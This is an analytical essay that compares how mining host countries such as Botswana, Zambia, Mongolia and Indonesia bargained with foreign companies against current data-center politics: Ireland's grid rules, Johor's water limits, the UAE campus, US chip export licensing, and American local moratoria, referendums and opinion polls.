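De Beers found diamonds at Orapa in 1967, a year after Botswana became independent. The government began with 15% of the company De Beers set up to mine them. De Beers then found more diamonds and wanted to open more mines, and by 1975 the government had raised its stake to 50%. That stake, taxes and royalties eventually gave the government roughly four-fifths of the joint company's profits.

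Botswana also made later gains when De Beers needed its signature. When the two sides renewed their sales agreement in 2011, De Beers agreed to move the sorting and selling of its diamonds from London to Gaborone, Botswana's capital. A state company also won the right to sell a tenth of the country's diamonds. A 2025 agreement raised that share to 30%, with later increases planned toward half, and extended the mining licences to 2054.

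Botswana had a strong bargaining position because it supplied most of De Beers' diamonds and the company had no comparable deposit elsewhere. Botswana could also ask for more when its contracts expired, without breaking them. But its position depends on demand for mined diamonds, which fell as laboratory-grown stones became cheap, and Botswana's economy shrank by about 3% in 2024.

The mine towns got hospitals and schools, and diamond money paid for roads and clinics across the country. But the government that had bargained as an equal with De Beers also overrode a small group of its own citizens, the San people of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve. It moved many of them out in 1997 and 2002, and in 2006 the High Court ruled that it had taken their land unlawfully. The government denied that diamonds were the reason, although the reserve contained a deposit that another company later mined.

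### Zambia's windfall tax

Zambia sold its state copper mines between 1997 and 2000, when prices were low and the mines were losing money. The buyers' contracts set a royalty of 0.6%, instead of the 3% in the mining law, and included stabilization clauses that lasted up to 20 years. Copper prices then rose several times over. In 2008 the government overrode the contracts with a new law, which set the royalty at 3%, raised the profit tax and added a windfall tax. The windfall tax took 25% of the copper price between $2.50 and $3.00 a pound, 50% of the next 50 cents and 75% of anything above $3.50.

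At a copper price of $3.80 a pound, a company owed 60 cents a pound in tax. A mine that spent $2.00 to produce each pound would have kept $1.20 before other taxes. A mine that spent $3.50 would have owed 60 cents on a margin of 30 cents. Because the tax depended on the copper price and not on costs, it hit old, high-cost mines hardest, although they earned the least rent.

Zambia's government had bargaining power because the copper price was high and the mines could not be moved. The price fell by about two-thirds in the second half of 2008. Companies laid off thousands of workers, and the government abolished the windfall tax in 2009. It kept the 3% royalty, a simple charge that most mines could pay even in a poor year, and doubled it in 2012.

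The tax changes did not address pollution. Villagers near the town of Chingola said waste from Konkola Copper Mines, owned by London-based Vedanta, had poisoned their water and fields. They sued in England, where the Supreme Court let their case go ahead in 2019, and Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability. In February 2025 a waste dam at another company's mine failed and sent acid toward the Kafue River, and the city of Kitwe had to shut off its water supply.

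### Mongolia buys a share on credit

Oyu Tolgoi, a huge copper and gold deposit in the Gobi desert, needed billions of dollars of work before it could produce anything to sell. Under an agreement signed in 2009, Mongolia received 34% of the mine and agreed to repeal a 68% windfall tax. It couldn't afford its share of the construction costs, so the foreign owners lent it the money, to be repaid with interest out of its future dividends. As costs rose, the debt grew and Mongolia faced a longer wait for its first dividend.

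Most of the valuable ore lay deep underground and was to be mined in a second phase. In 2013, with the open pit already running, the government disputed the mine's costs and taxes. Rio Tinto, the operator, stopped work on the underground phase, and Mongolia, which was short of foreign money, settled in 2015. By 2022 Rio Tinto had sunk billions into the underground mine and needed the government's approval to start producing from it. The foreign owners wrote off about $2.4 billion of Mongolia's debt, and the work went ahead.

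Vernon's obsolescing bargain therefore worked in stages at Oyu Tolgoi. The company had the stronger position whenever it could still withhold a large investment, but the advantage passed to the host government once the company had spent the money and needed another permit. A company that builds a data center in phases gives the host government similar chances to bargain, provided each phase needs a separate approval.

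Herders near Oyu Tolgoi had lost pasture, and the company had diverted a river they relied on. In 2012 they complained to the office that investigates projects financed by the World Bank's private-sector arm. In 2017 the herders, the company and the district government signed agreements on compensation, wells and pasture. The 2022 debt relief improved the government's finances but was not directly connected to the herders' losses.

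### Indonesia keeps its nickel ore at home

Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2014 so that foreign steelmakers who wanted the metal would have to smelt it in the country. The government relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2020. Indonesia had one of the world's largest nickel reserves, and Chinese steelmakers had few other places to buy that much ore.

Chinese companies built large smelting complexes, and Indonesia's exports of nickel products grew from about $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022. Indonesia kept only part of this income, because foreign companies owned many of the smelters and had long tax holidays. A World Trade Organization panel ruled against the export ban in 2022. Indonesia appealed, but the appeals body had too few judges to hear the case, and the ban stayed in place.

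The industry brought pollution to people living near the smelters. Many of the plants burn coal for power, and mining for the ore has cleared forest and muddied coastal water. An explosion at a smelter in Morowali, on the island of Sulawesi, killed 21 workers in December 2023. Of the four governments, Indonesia's probably changed the structure of its industry most, but it also moved harm from China to Indonesia.

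### Ireland rations its grid

A government that hosts data centers can withhold grid connections instead of ore. Ireland attracted technology companies with low corporate tax and access to European customers. Data centers used about 5% of its electricity in 2015, now use more than 20%, and are forecast to use 30% by 2030, according to NRDC's *The Global AI Buildout Needs Energy Transition Guardrails*. Ireland has 82 data centers in operation, 14 under construction and another 40 with planning permission.

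In 2021 the Irish energy regulator told the grid operators to judge each data center's application to connect by whether the local grid could cope and whether the data center could generate its own power or cut its demand. Around Dublin, this amounted to a halt on new connections. The regulator replaced the 2021 instruction in December 2025. A new data center must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the demand it requests. After a six-year transition, it must also cover 80% of its yearly use with electricity from new Irish renewable projects.

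Ireland could set these demanding terms because its grid was full and companies still wanted to be there. But the terms apply only to new data centers, and the existing ones, which account for the 20%, kept their connections. Zambia overrode its old contracts and ended up with a legal fight as well as a tax. Ireland avoided such a fight but gave up most of its influence over sites that were already running.

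Households have a stake in this because Ireland, like PJM in the United States, has a capacity market, and customers pay for its contracts through their bills. Gas plants won 67% of these contracts between 2018 and 2024, worth €5 billion. NRDC argues that data centers' growth could raise these costs, but the €5 billion covers capacity for all customers, so it doesn't show how much data centers have added so far. The requirement for generation could limit that cost. It could also put gas turbines next to people's homes, so a national rule that protects bills also needs a local limit on exhaust and noise.

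### Chile and Uruguay under pressure over water

In Chile and Uruguay, the pressure came from residents. Chile approved a Google data center in Santiago in 2020. Its design could have drawn 169 liters of water a second during a drought that had already lasted a decade. After a court partly overturned the permit in 2024, Google said it would apply again with an air-cooled design. Google also switched to air cooling in Uruguay after similar opposition.

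Both changes came before the buildings opened, when switching cooling systems meant new drawings and some delay. They removed most of the expected demand for cooling water, which benefited the local area even though neither government won a larger payment. But nobody can measure the water saved, because neither site ever ran on the old design.

### Johor's water limits

Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they were straining its land, water and electricity. Many developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which offered cheaper land, affordable power and a supportive government. The pause relieved Singapore's grid but shifted part of the strain to Johor, which gained US$35 billion in investment as a result, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

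Data centers and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Even so, the state of Johor has tightened its terms. In late 2025 it banned two categories of data center that use up to 50 million liters of water a day for cooling. Developers must also show where their electricity will come from, and the state increasingly expects some of it to be renewable.

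In November 2026 Johor's chief minister said the state had approved 21 million liters of treated water a day for 19 data centers, which had originally asked for 73 million (Free Malaysia Today, *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres*, 2026). One project of the banned type could have used more than twice the approved total. Some operators have found other water sources or cooling methods. The Chinese company ZDATA told Reuters that its data center runs entirely on treated wastewater, and Japan's NTT plans closed-loop cooling.

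That makes Johor the best example here of a government using its power directly on a local harm. Several things are still missing from the evidence:

- The 21 million liters is what the data centers may use, and meter readings would be needed to show what they do use.
- Applicants may have asked for more than they needed, so the cut from 73 million could overstate the saving.
- The approved amount is about 1% of the state's average production, which says little about a hot week in one district.

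The 1% is also only the current share. The property consultancy JLL expects Johor's capacity to grow eightfold, to 7,000 megawatts. If water approvals grew at the same rate, they would reach about 170 million liters a day, or 8% of current production. Newer cooling systems should keep the actual figure lower, but a limit for each project won't cap the total if the state keeps approving more.

Officials disagree about how careful the approvals have been. Johor denies that data centers caused a recent fall in reservoir levels (Berita Harian, *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus*, 2026) and says that every application passes a technical review before it gets planning permission. A month earlier, Malaysia's investment minister, Johari Ghani, told parliament that projects sometimes win approval without anyone considering the available water (Alhadjri, *Johari warns states against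 overcommitting water for data centres*, 2026). Publishing each site's monthly water use alongside reservoir levels would help settle the disagreement.

Water rules also do not address other complaints. Protests over a complex at Johor's southern tip were the first in the country against a data center. *Johor's data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that residents elsewhere in the state worry about noise and about new transmission towers, which they think will make their homes harder to sell. Scientific evidence has not established a health risk at the distances involved. A fall in house prices would still be a real loss, and sales records from before and after the towers went up could show whether prices have fallen.

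Selangor, Malaysia's richest state, has instead focused on getting 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems, because, in the words of its investment chief, data centers have brought "limited spillover to the local economy." The rule resembles a small-scale version of Indonesia's nickel policy, without the pollution of a smelter. It may create skilled jobs in Malaysian companies, but it would not reduce the noise from cooling systems.

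Stricter terms don't seem to have ended the boom. A property analyst told Reuters that developers were making more inquiries in Thailand, but he also ranked Johor among the most stable places to build.

### The Emirates pay to host

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has bargained on a much larger scale. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The UAE therefore owns much of the campus, and its hardest negotiation was with the U.S. government.

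The UAE offered land, energy and money. It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for Nvidia's AI chips and other American technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Most governments in this history asked a foreign company to invest in their country, but the UAE also had to invest abroad to get its project, as OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* confirms.

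Abu Dhabi also spent before it knew the final terms. Construction of the first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, was well under way in October 2025 while the American rules for exporting the chips were still undefined, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Washington could have raised its demands after Abu Dhabi had invested, just as host governments in the mining histories could after a company had invested. The first advanced Nvidia chips had reached the country by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

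War changed Stargate UAE more than any negotiation did. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now plan to spread the project's later phases across the country, put some of them underground, and add air defenses. G42 says work is going ahead as planned.

Few American counties have to consider this local harm. The first phase is near an air base that Iran had also attacked, and the site's location was not public until Iran published a map, so people living nearby may not have known they were at risk. Spreading the buildings out makes the country's computing harder to destroy but could expose more places to the same risk.

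The campus could also affect everyone's electricity. At full size, it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The published terms cover chips, megawatts and investment, but include no measurements of noise, water or air near the site that residents could use.

### A licence from Washington

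Few countries that host mines have faced anything like the American export controls on AI chips. Mining companies can buy trucks and drills from suppliers in several countries, and once the equipment arrives, the seller's government rarely controls whose ore it is used to mine. Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips come from American designers, and American export law applies to them wherever they go.

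Since October 2022 the United States has restricted shipments of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies then rented the same kinds of chips in data centers abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop them from getting around the controls this way, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences.

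Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the two requirements that matter most to hosts. The first applies everywhere. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The second requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States.

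"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. With their cooling, they draw about one megawatt. A 100-megawatt data center would therefore pass the threshold by renting out around 1% of its capacity to Chinese customers, or less with newer chips.

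Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between several buildings. A change of use needs a licence too, so the operator can't install the chips for a European customer and later hand them to a Chinese one without a licence.

The rule also applies to deals companies have already made. Data centers that were providing significant computing to Chinese companies before November 19 have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. In guidance dated May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had said that bona fide operators did not have to stop. A stabilization clause in a contract with Malaysia would not help such an operator, because Malaysia did not write the rule.

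The US government can use this power again each time a data center replaces its chips. A host country that received its first chips on generous terms may need new licences before the building is paid for.

### How the chip rule changes Malaysia's position

Even before the rule came out, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia might never open. He said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, with half of it meant for Chinese clients, and that the expected profit could outweigh the penalty for not using it. These are the opinions of a few people, most of them unnamed, and the paused financing could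 resume.

The exemption for American companies also weakens Malaysia's bargaining position. Japanese and Singaporean operators now have to wait for a licence to bring advanced chips to Johor, while American operators don't. If delay is as expensive in Johor as Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for American sites, some non-American operators will go to a country not on the list, and Johor will have fewer companies competing for its power and water.

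Malaysia's government has mostly complied. Johari told data-center operators to follow the American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 24 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company, and six related firms, alleging that they might divert chips. Malaysia then told its data centers not to rent space to any of them.

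Malaysia has resisted on one point. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on December 1 that he would accept a condition that chips made by American companies in Malaysia go only to the United States. But he would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Because American companies need its chip factories, Malaysia has some influence in Washington that a country with only data centers would lack, although the rule on data centers took effect without Malaysia's consent.

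Brazil has a similar problem. According to *Engines of progress or machines of exploitation* (Clements, 2026), TikTok plans a $40.5 billion data-center investment in one of the country's poorest states, where protesters have raised concerns about its water use and the rights of Indigenous peoples. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, so the project would probably need American licences if it relies on advanced American chips. Brazil could relax its environmental rules to win the investment and still lose it if Washington refuses those licences.

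Losing a data center project could spare people in Johor its water use and pylons, a relief their own government never negotiated. But if the utility has already built the power lines, other customers may have to pay for them. Large-load tariffs in the United States try to limit this risk.

### What each host can withhold

Ore gave countries with mines bargaining power that countries hosting data centers can only partly reproduce. Botswana's government waited decades for better terms, and its diamonds stayed in place the whole time. A country that hosts data centers can lose its advantages when another country builds power plants or speeds up its permits.

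| Source of power | When it is strong | What can weaken it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore in the ground | The deposit is rich and rivals are few | Lower prices or substitutes | Botswana, Indonesia |
| Available electricity | Other grids are full | New supply elsewhere, or generators on site | Ireland |
| Land | The state owns a site the company wants | Many other suitable plots | The Netherlands |
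| Speed | Companies are racing each other | Faster permits elsewhere; it ends when the building opens | The UAE |
| Domestic demand | Many customers need computing nearby | A small market, or work that can run anywhere | Ireland, as a base for Europe |
| Data rules | The law requires companies to store data in the country | Companies can keep that data in a small site and train AI elsewhere | India |

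Rules on where data is stored come closest to giving a government the bargaining power it has over ore, because a company that wants the country's customers can't comply by storing their data abroad. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India, so no other country can attract that storage by offering better terms. But payment records take up little space compared with a cluster that trains AI models, so the rule gives India power over some data centers and hardly any over the largest.

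Land is usually the weakest of these, but the Netherlands was an exception. Meta hid its identity from Dutch local authorities until they had finished negotiating over what would have been the country's largest data center, according to Clements. The town, Zeewolde, approved the plan, but the national government owned part of the site, and Meta gave up the project in 2022 when opposition grew in parliament.

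Cities have also tried to strengthen their position by acting together. In July 2026, more than 40 of them, including London, Mumbai and Nairobi, signed a Global Urban Data Centres Pact, which calls on developers to pay for infrastructure upgrades and invest in local needs. If the signatories held to the same minimum terms, a developer would gain less by making them compete. But many of the largest sites are in rural areas, which the pact doesn't cover.

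In Australia, Senator David Pocock has compared data centers with the country's gas fields, where he says foreign companies paid too little tax while households faced high prices. He contrasts this with Norway, which saved its oil and gas wealth in a public fund. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *To Avoid US-Style AI Backlash, Australian Data Centres Need Collective Sovereignty* agrees that Australians deserve a fair return but says the comparison misses much of what AI affects, such as work and education. It proposes public shares in critical data centers and computing time reserved for schools and hospitals.

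Mongolia's experience is a reason for governments to be careful about taking shares in data centers. A government that borrows to buy its stake can wait many years for a dividend, and by then the servers will have needed replacing several times. If it instead reserved computing time, that time would be available as soon as the data center opened. It would benefit students and patients across the country, but people living next to the site would get no more of it than anyone else.

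### When the nation gains and the neighbors don't

In three of these countries, people living near the projects won something only by acting outside the main negotiation. Zambian villagers sued a parent company in England, Mongolian herders complained to a lender, and residents of Santiago went to an environmental court. Their governments had been bargaining over tax and debt, or trying to attract investment. Clements argues that protections become much harder to win once companies have signed the deals and invested the money. The Zambian and Mongolian cases fit that view, since both groups waited years for a settlement after the damage began.

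Johor and Ireland did better when they directly restricted the use of water and electricity. Limiting water use reduces the strain on reservoirs whether or not the treasury earns money from it, and refusing a grid connection leaves that power for other users. Neither government had to divide up a payment or trust a local council to spend it well.

When a company needs its approval, a government can also bargain for the people who live near the site. When Rio Tinto needed approval for its underground mine, Mongolia could have asked for independent monitoring of the herders' wells as well as debt relief. Ireland could require an existing data center to meet limits on noise and generator exhaust whenever it asks for a larger connection. These conditions would cost a company far less than a delay in approval, so a government wouldn't have to give up much revenue to get them.

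## Local bans, ballots and opinion data on data centers

Many American communities are now trying to keep data centers out rather than negotiate better terms. A successful ban protects neighbors more completely than any noise limit, but a ban may come too late to stop a project or may send it to another neighborhood.

### Do local restrictions stop construction?

Miklian matched 2,191 American data center projects with 603 moratoria and other restrictions that local governments in 445 counties adopted between January 2017 and October 2026. Of these restrictions, 534 date from 2026. In 256 of the counties, there was no data center project on record, so officials there seem to have been preparing for future developers.

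Counties that did have a project tended to act quickly. Miklian found 33 that adopted their first restriction within six months of the first announcement, nine in the next six months and 12 in the year after that. Residents need to hear about a project early to respond that quickly, and NDAs can prevent this. Local news helps residents find out. By the month a project first appeared in Miklian's records, journalists had covered it in 60% of counties with at least three news outlets and in 40% of counties with fewer.

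Miklian examined 898 projects with a known announcement month to see whether restrictions stop construction. For 110 of them, a local government in the same county adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. Of those 110, 16% had started construction by October 2026, compared with 47% of the others.

Much of that gap reflects the age of the projects. Developers announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, so those projects had at most ten months to break ground, while a project announced in early 2024 had more than two years. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to 7.9. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 16.8 points to an increase of 2, so the restrictions may have had a large effect or none. Only 15 of the restricted projects are old enough to have a full year of data.

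| Projects | Number | Started by October 2026 | Adjusted gap from unrestricted projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction in the county | 788 | 47% | – |
| Early restriction | 110 | 16% | −7.9 points |
| Early restriction, with opposition recorded before it | 71 | 24% | −1.4 points |
| Early restriction, with no opposition recorded before it | 39 | 3% | −20.2 points |

Miklian had expected the largest gap where residents organized before officials voted, but he found the reverse. The difference between the last two groups is 18.8 points (interval 6.7 to 31.1). He suggests that a permit application gives residents something to organize against but also exempts the project from a pause on new applications. In Independence, Missouri, for example, the pause exempts a data center that was already under review. If a council acts before anyone protests, the developer may not yet have secured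 any rights.

That explanation is plausible, but the result depends on 39 projects and on patchy records of opposition. AI coders compared 100 entries from one of Miklian's four sources on opposition with excerpts from the underlying documents, and the excerpts fully confirmed the group named in the entry in only seven cases. Some of the 39 projects may have faced protests that nobody recorded. Miklian also counts a project as restricted if any local government in its county adopted a rule, even though a city's ban doesn't apply to land outside the city.

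The cancellations don't settle the question either. Developers canceled 24 of the 110 restricted projects, but ten of those cancellations came before the restriction and six came in the same month. The restrictions can't have caused the ten earlier cancellations, although developers might have canceled because they expected a restriction.

In his abstract, Miklian is more confident than these estimates justify. He describes "successful resisters" who act within six months, but success there means adopting a restriction, which may not stop a project. He also describes a "strong proximity spillover effect" between neighboring counties, but his estimate for neighbors that share an opposition group rests on five adoptions, and its interval includes zero. The abstract gives the direction of each result without its uncertainty, so a reader who stops there could conclude that early bans work, when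 it is too soon to know.

### Voters against data centers

Residents who don't trust their council to refuse a data center can sometimes put the question on the ballot. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided by about 2 to 1 to restrict future data centers, according to Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*. The city must now get voters' approval before it offers a data center developer a tax incentive. Ballotpedia (2026) describes a $15 billion campus that the developer Vantage had already planned there for OpenAI and Oracle, but the measure wasn't aimed at that project. A judge let the vote go ahead but warned that the result could later prove invalid, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

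Monterey Park, California, went further in June with the country's first voter-enacted ban. It passed with 88% of the vote and stays in force unless voters reverse it, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The developer whose data center started the dispute had already withdrawn in March, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported. The campaign may have driven the developer away, but the ban affects only later proposals.

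Miklian counted 42 data center questions on ballots in 39 places in the November 3 elections. The side opposed to data centers won every one, with between 60% and 88% of the vote. His abstract misleadingly describes them as 42 proposals that voters rejected. Voters approved 29 of them, of which 26 were binding bans, pauses or conditions on developers and three were advisory restrictions. They rejected the other 13, which favored development. Only six of those 13 were binding, and four of the six were rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. Most of the votes therefore set general rules for data centers, and few refused a particular project.

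Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 contests. The exception was Harwood, where voters rejected, 325 to 105, a measure requiring independent reviews and public hearings for large developments. The measure covered other industries too, and the mayor argued that a city its size couldn't afford it. It would not have affected the Applied Digital campus already under way there.

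Data center questions usually reach the ballot in places where people already feel strongly about them, so the median result of 77% doesn't measure national opposition. The results do show that the opposition crosses party lines. Of the 38 places Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential election, 29 had voted Republican.

### New York and the tribal nations

New York has the first statewide pause on permits for large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's order of July 14, 2026, stops the state from issuing discretionary environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.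 The order exempts some uses, including medical care and education. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) stresses that it is not a blanket moratorium.

New York legislators want to go further than the state's existing data center moratorium. In June they passed a bill that would pause permits for data centers above 20 megawatts for one year and create new electricity and water rate classes, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* that the bill was still on its way to the governor in early December.

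A moratorium protects neighbors permanently only if the government uses the time to write better rules. In November, 24 groups complained that the draft plan for New York's study concentrates on how data centers connect to the grid and neglects bills, air, water and noise, according to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). The groups oppose the buildout, but their complaint is specific, and the state can still widen the study. Starting with the grid may also be reasonable. One person interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists advised governments to focus on energy infrastructure during a moratorium, because it affects air quality and water supply as well as bills. That approach would work in New York if the study of power supply also covered exhaust from generators.

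Tribal nations are sovereign governments, so they can refuse projects on their own land with more authority than most counties. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians have adopted moratoria, according to the advocacy group Moms Clean Air Force. The Muscogee Nation's council rejected a hyperscale data center after two citizens held town halls about the risks. Others are undecided. The Cherokee Nation has a task force studying the effects, and the Osage Nation is considering data centers as a source of income beyond gaming. These decisions are closer to mining's consent standard than a county hearing is, because the people consulted can refuse the project. However, a nation can't refuse a data center just outside its boundary, even though it could use the same river.

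### What people object to

Polls also find broad opposition. Seven in ten Americans would oppose the construction of an AI data center, according to a March 2026 Gallup poll cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation. In Ohio, 71% of people favor a temporary ban on new data centers, according to a university poll reported in Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. More than half of midterm voters nationwide called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote, according to a poll cited in Miller (2026), *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*. That question combined data centers with AI in general, so some of those voters may have been thinking about AI's effect on their jobs.

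People are less certain about particular harms. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, cite these results from the Pew Research Center:

| Effect of data centers on | Negative | Positive | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% | 64% |

They also cite a 2025 survey by Airedale by Modine, which sells cooling equipment to data centers. In that survey, 45% of people expected a data center to be good for their community and 19% expected it to be bad. The company has an interest in a favorable answer, but the wording may also matter, because people may think of tax revenue when asked about their community and of noise when asked about living nearby.

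Polls with fixed questions can miss reasons that nobody thought to ask about. Koyama and colleagues therefore used an AI model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centers, written up to January 2026. It labeled 31% as opposed, 12% as in favor and the rest as neither. Among the opposing posts, 43% were about water and electricity use, and 34% were about secrecy and disputed approvals. Another 13% called for political action such as a national pause, and 8% were about who would benefit and who would pay. Better cooling might address many of the objections about water and electricity, but it would not address those about secrecy.

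The method probably overstates the opposition. The labeling rules counted a post as opposed if it reported the rejection of a data center, even if its writer took no side. The researchers also grouped the AI model's short explanations of the posts instead of the posts.

Reddit users are also not representative of the people who live near data centers, as Koyama and colleagues acknowledge. People who live far from a data center can worry about its water use, but they don't hear its noise. Noise is missing from the leading terms in all four groups of posts, although the Federation of American Scientists found it to be one of the three most consistent concerns behind local data center rules, along with water and power bills.

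Several people told the federation that residents used to complain about noise, air pollution or a site's distance from homes, but that over the past six to twelve months many had come to oppose data centers in general. The Reddit posts that attracted the most attention are consistent with this shift, since they were about national news such as Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause. Making a data center quieter won't satisfy someone who objects to AI.

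### Earlier bans on fracking

Local bans on fracking have a longer history. Miklian cites sociologist Fedor Dokshin's 2016 study of towns in New York State. Residents were more likely to win a ban where they worried about drilling nearby and where few landowners stood to earn money from gas leases. By that logic, data centers should be easier to ban than gas wells, because gas companies can pay many landowners in a town, while a data center developer may buy the whole site from one or two.

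New York's fracking dispute also shows that a pause can last for years. In 2008 the state held back large-scale fracking while it prepared a generic environmental impact statement, the same kind of study it is now preparing for data centers. The state's highest court upheld local bans in June 2014, and that December the governor's administration announced a statewide ban. A developer worried that Hochul's one-year study will also run long might reasonably look at other states.

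Voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking in November 2014, and in May 2015 the state took away cities' power to ban it. Cities kept some control over noise, traffic and the distance between wells and homes, as long as their rules were "commercially reasonable".

Even if a local ban on data centers stays in force, it may only move the harm, because a data center can open somewhere else. A fracking ban that stays in force, by contrast, keeps the gas under the town in the ground.

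### Where the refused projects go

Researchers have not systematically tracked where developers go after a data center is refused. Miklian's records show cancellations but not where each developer went next. Koyama and colleagues cite an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025, but this figure combines two outcomes that affect neighbors very differently. A stalled project may also return. Google kept its options on a site in Luxembourg while its data center there stayed suspended for years, according to research that Miklian cites.

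Some displacement is certain. Singapore's pause sent developers to Johor, and xAI put more turbines in Mississippi after the dispute in Memphis. Whether a move reduces the total harm depends on the new site. If a city refuses a data center that 400 households would have heard, and the developer builds in an industrial area with 20 households nearby, 380 fewer households hear it. If the developer instead builds in a county with 400 households nearby and no noise limit, the refusal has protected one group of people by moving the harm to another.

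Refusals could push data centers toward places less able to object, but the evidence for this is mixed. Counties with fewer news outlets were less likely to have early coverage of a project, but Miklian found that early coverage made little difference to whether a county adopted a restriction. In the five months after the announcement month, 11 of 82 counties with early coverage adopted one, compared with 10 of 82 without it.

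Restrictions in neighboring cities can make it harder for a developer to move a project a short distance. Near Monterey Park, the cities of Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park have adopted temporary moratoria, and Alhambra has banned data centers. A developer may look farther away instead, which researchers could check by following its next application. They would need to compare the cooling systems, generators and number of nearby homes at the old and new sites.

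### Does refusal win better terms?

A refusal might also lead the company to improve its offer, up to what it would cost to go elsewhere. Hochul is using her pause to seek better terms. In her announcement (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*), she promises a framework for securing community investment from developers and a law to repeal sales-tax exemptions for massive data centers. OpenAI and other companies have responded to the restrictions by marketing their projects with promises of perks and community benefits (Rogelberg 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*).

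Residents of Frederick County, Maryland, sought a referendum to cancel a 2,614-acre zone that the county had approved for data centers. The state's highest court blocked the vote, ruling that zoning ordinances are not subject to referendums. The county then negotiated its $110 million agreement, with a noise limit well below what the zoning allowed. Public anger may have helped the county get those terms, but the threat of a vote was already gone, and the developer may have had other reasons to accept them.

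How a place restricts data centers also affects what it can negotiate later. Monterey Park's council can't offer permission in exchange for quieter equipment, because only voters can lift the ban. That suits residents who don't want a data center on any terms. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a measure passed in November requires voter approval for projects above $450 million on undeveloped parts of a former General Motors site, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion campus. A developer there can still win permission by offering terms that most voters accept.

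But most voters won't live within earshot of the data center. A large citywide tax cut could win the vote over the objections of the 200 households closest to the generators. So a city that lets voters decide still needs a noise limit that applies if they approve the project.

### Should states override local bans?

A state legislature can overrule local bans on data centers, as Texas did with Denton's ban on fracking. Supporters of an override can argue that data centers serve people far beyond one town and may pay taxes that benefit the whole state. If each town looks after only its own residents, projects may end up wherever resistance is weakest, while a state could direct them to places with spare power and few homes. Supporters can also argue that a council that gives in to the crowd at a hearing may not be doing what most residents want. Miklian cites research showing that homeowners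 with time to attend hearings have too much influence over land-use decisions.

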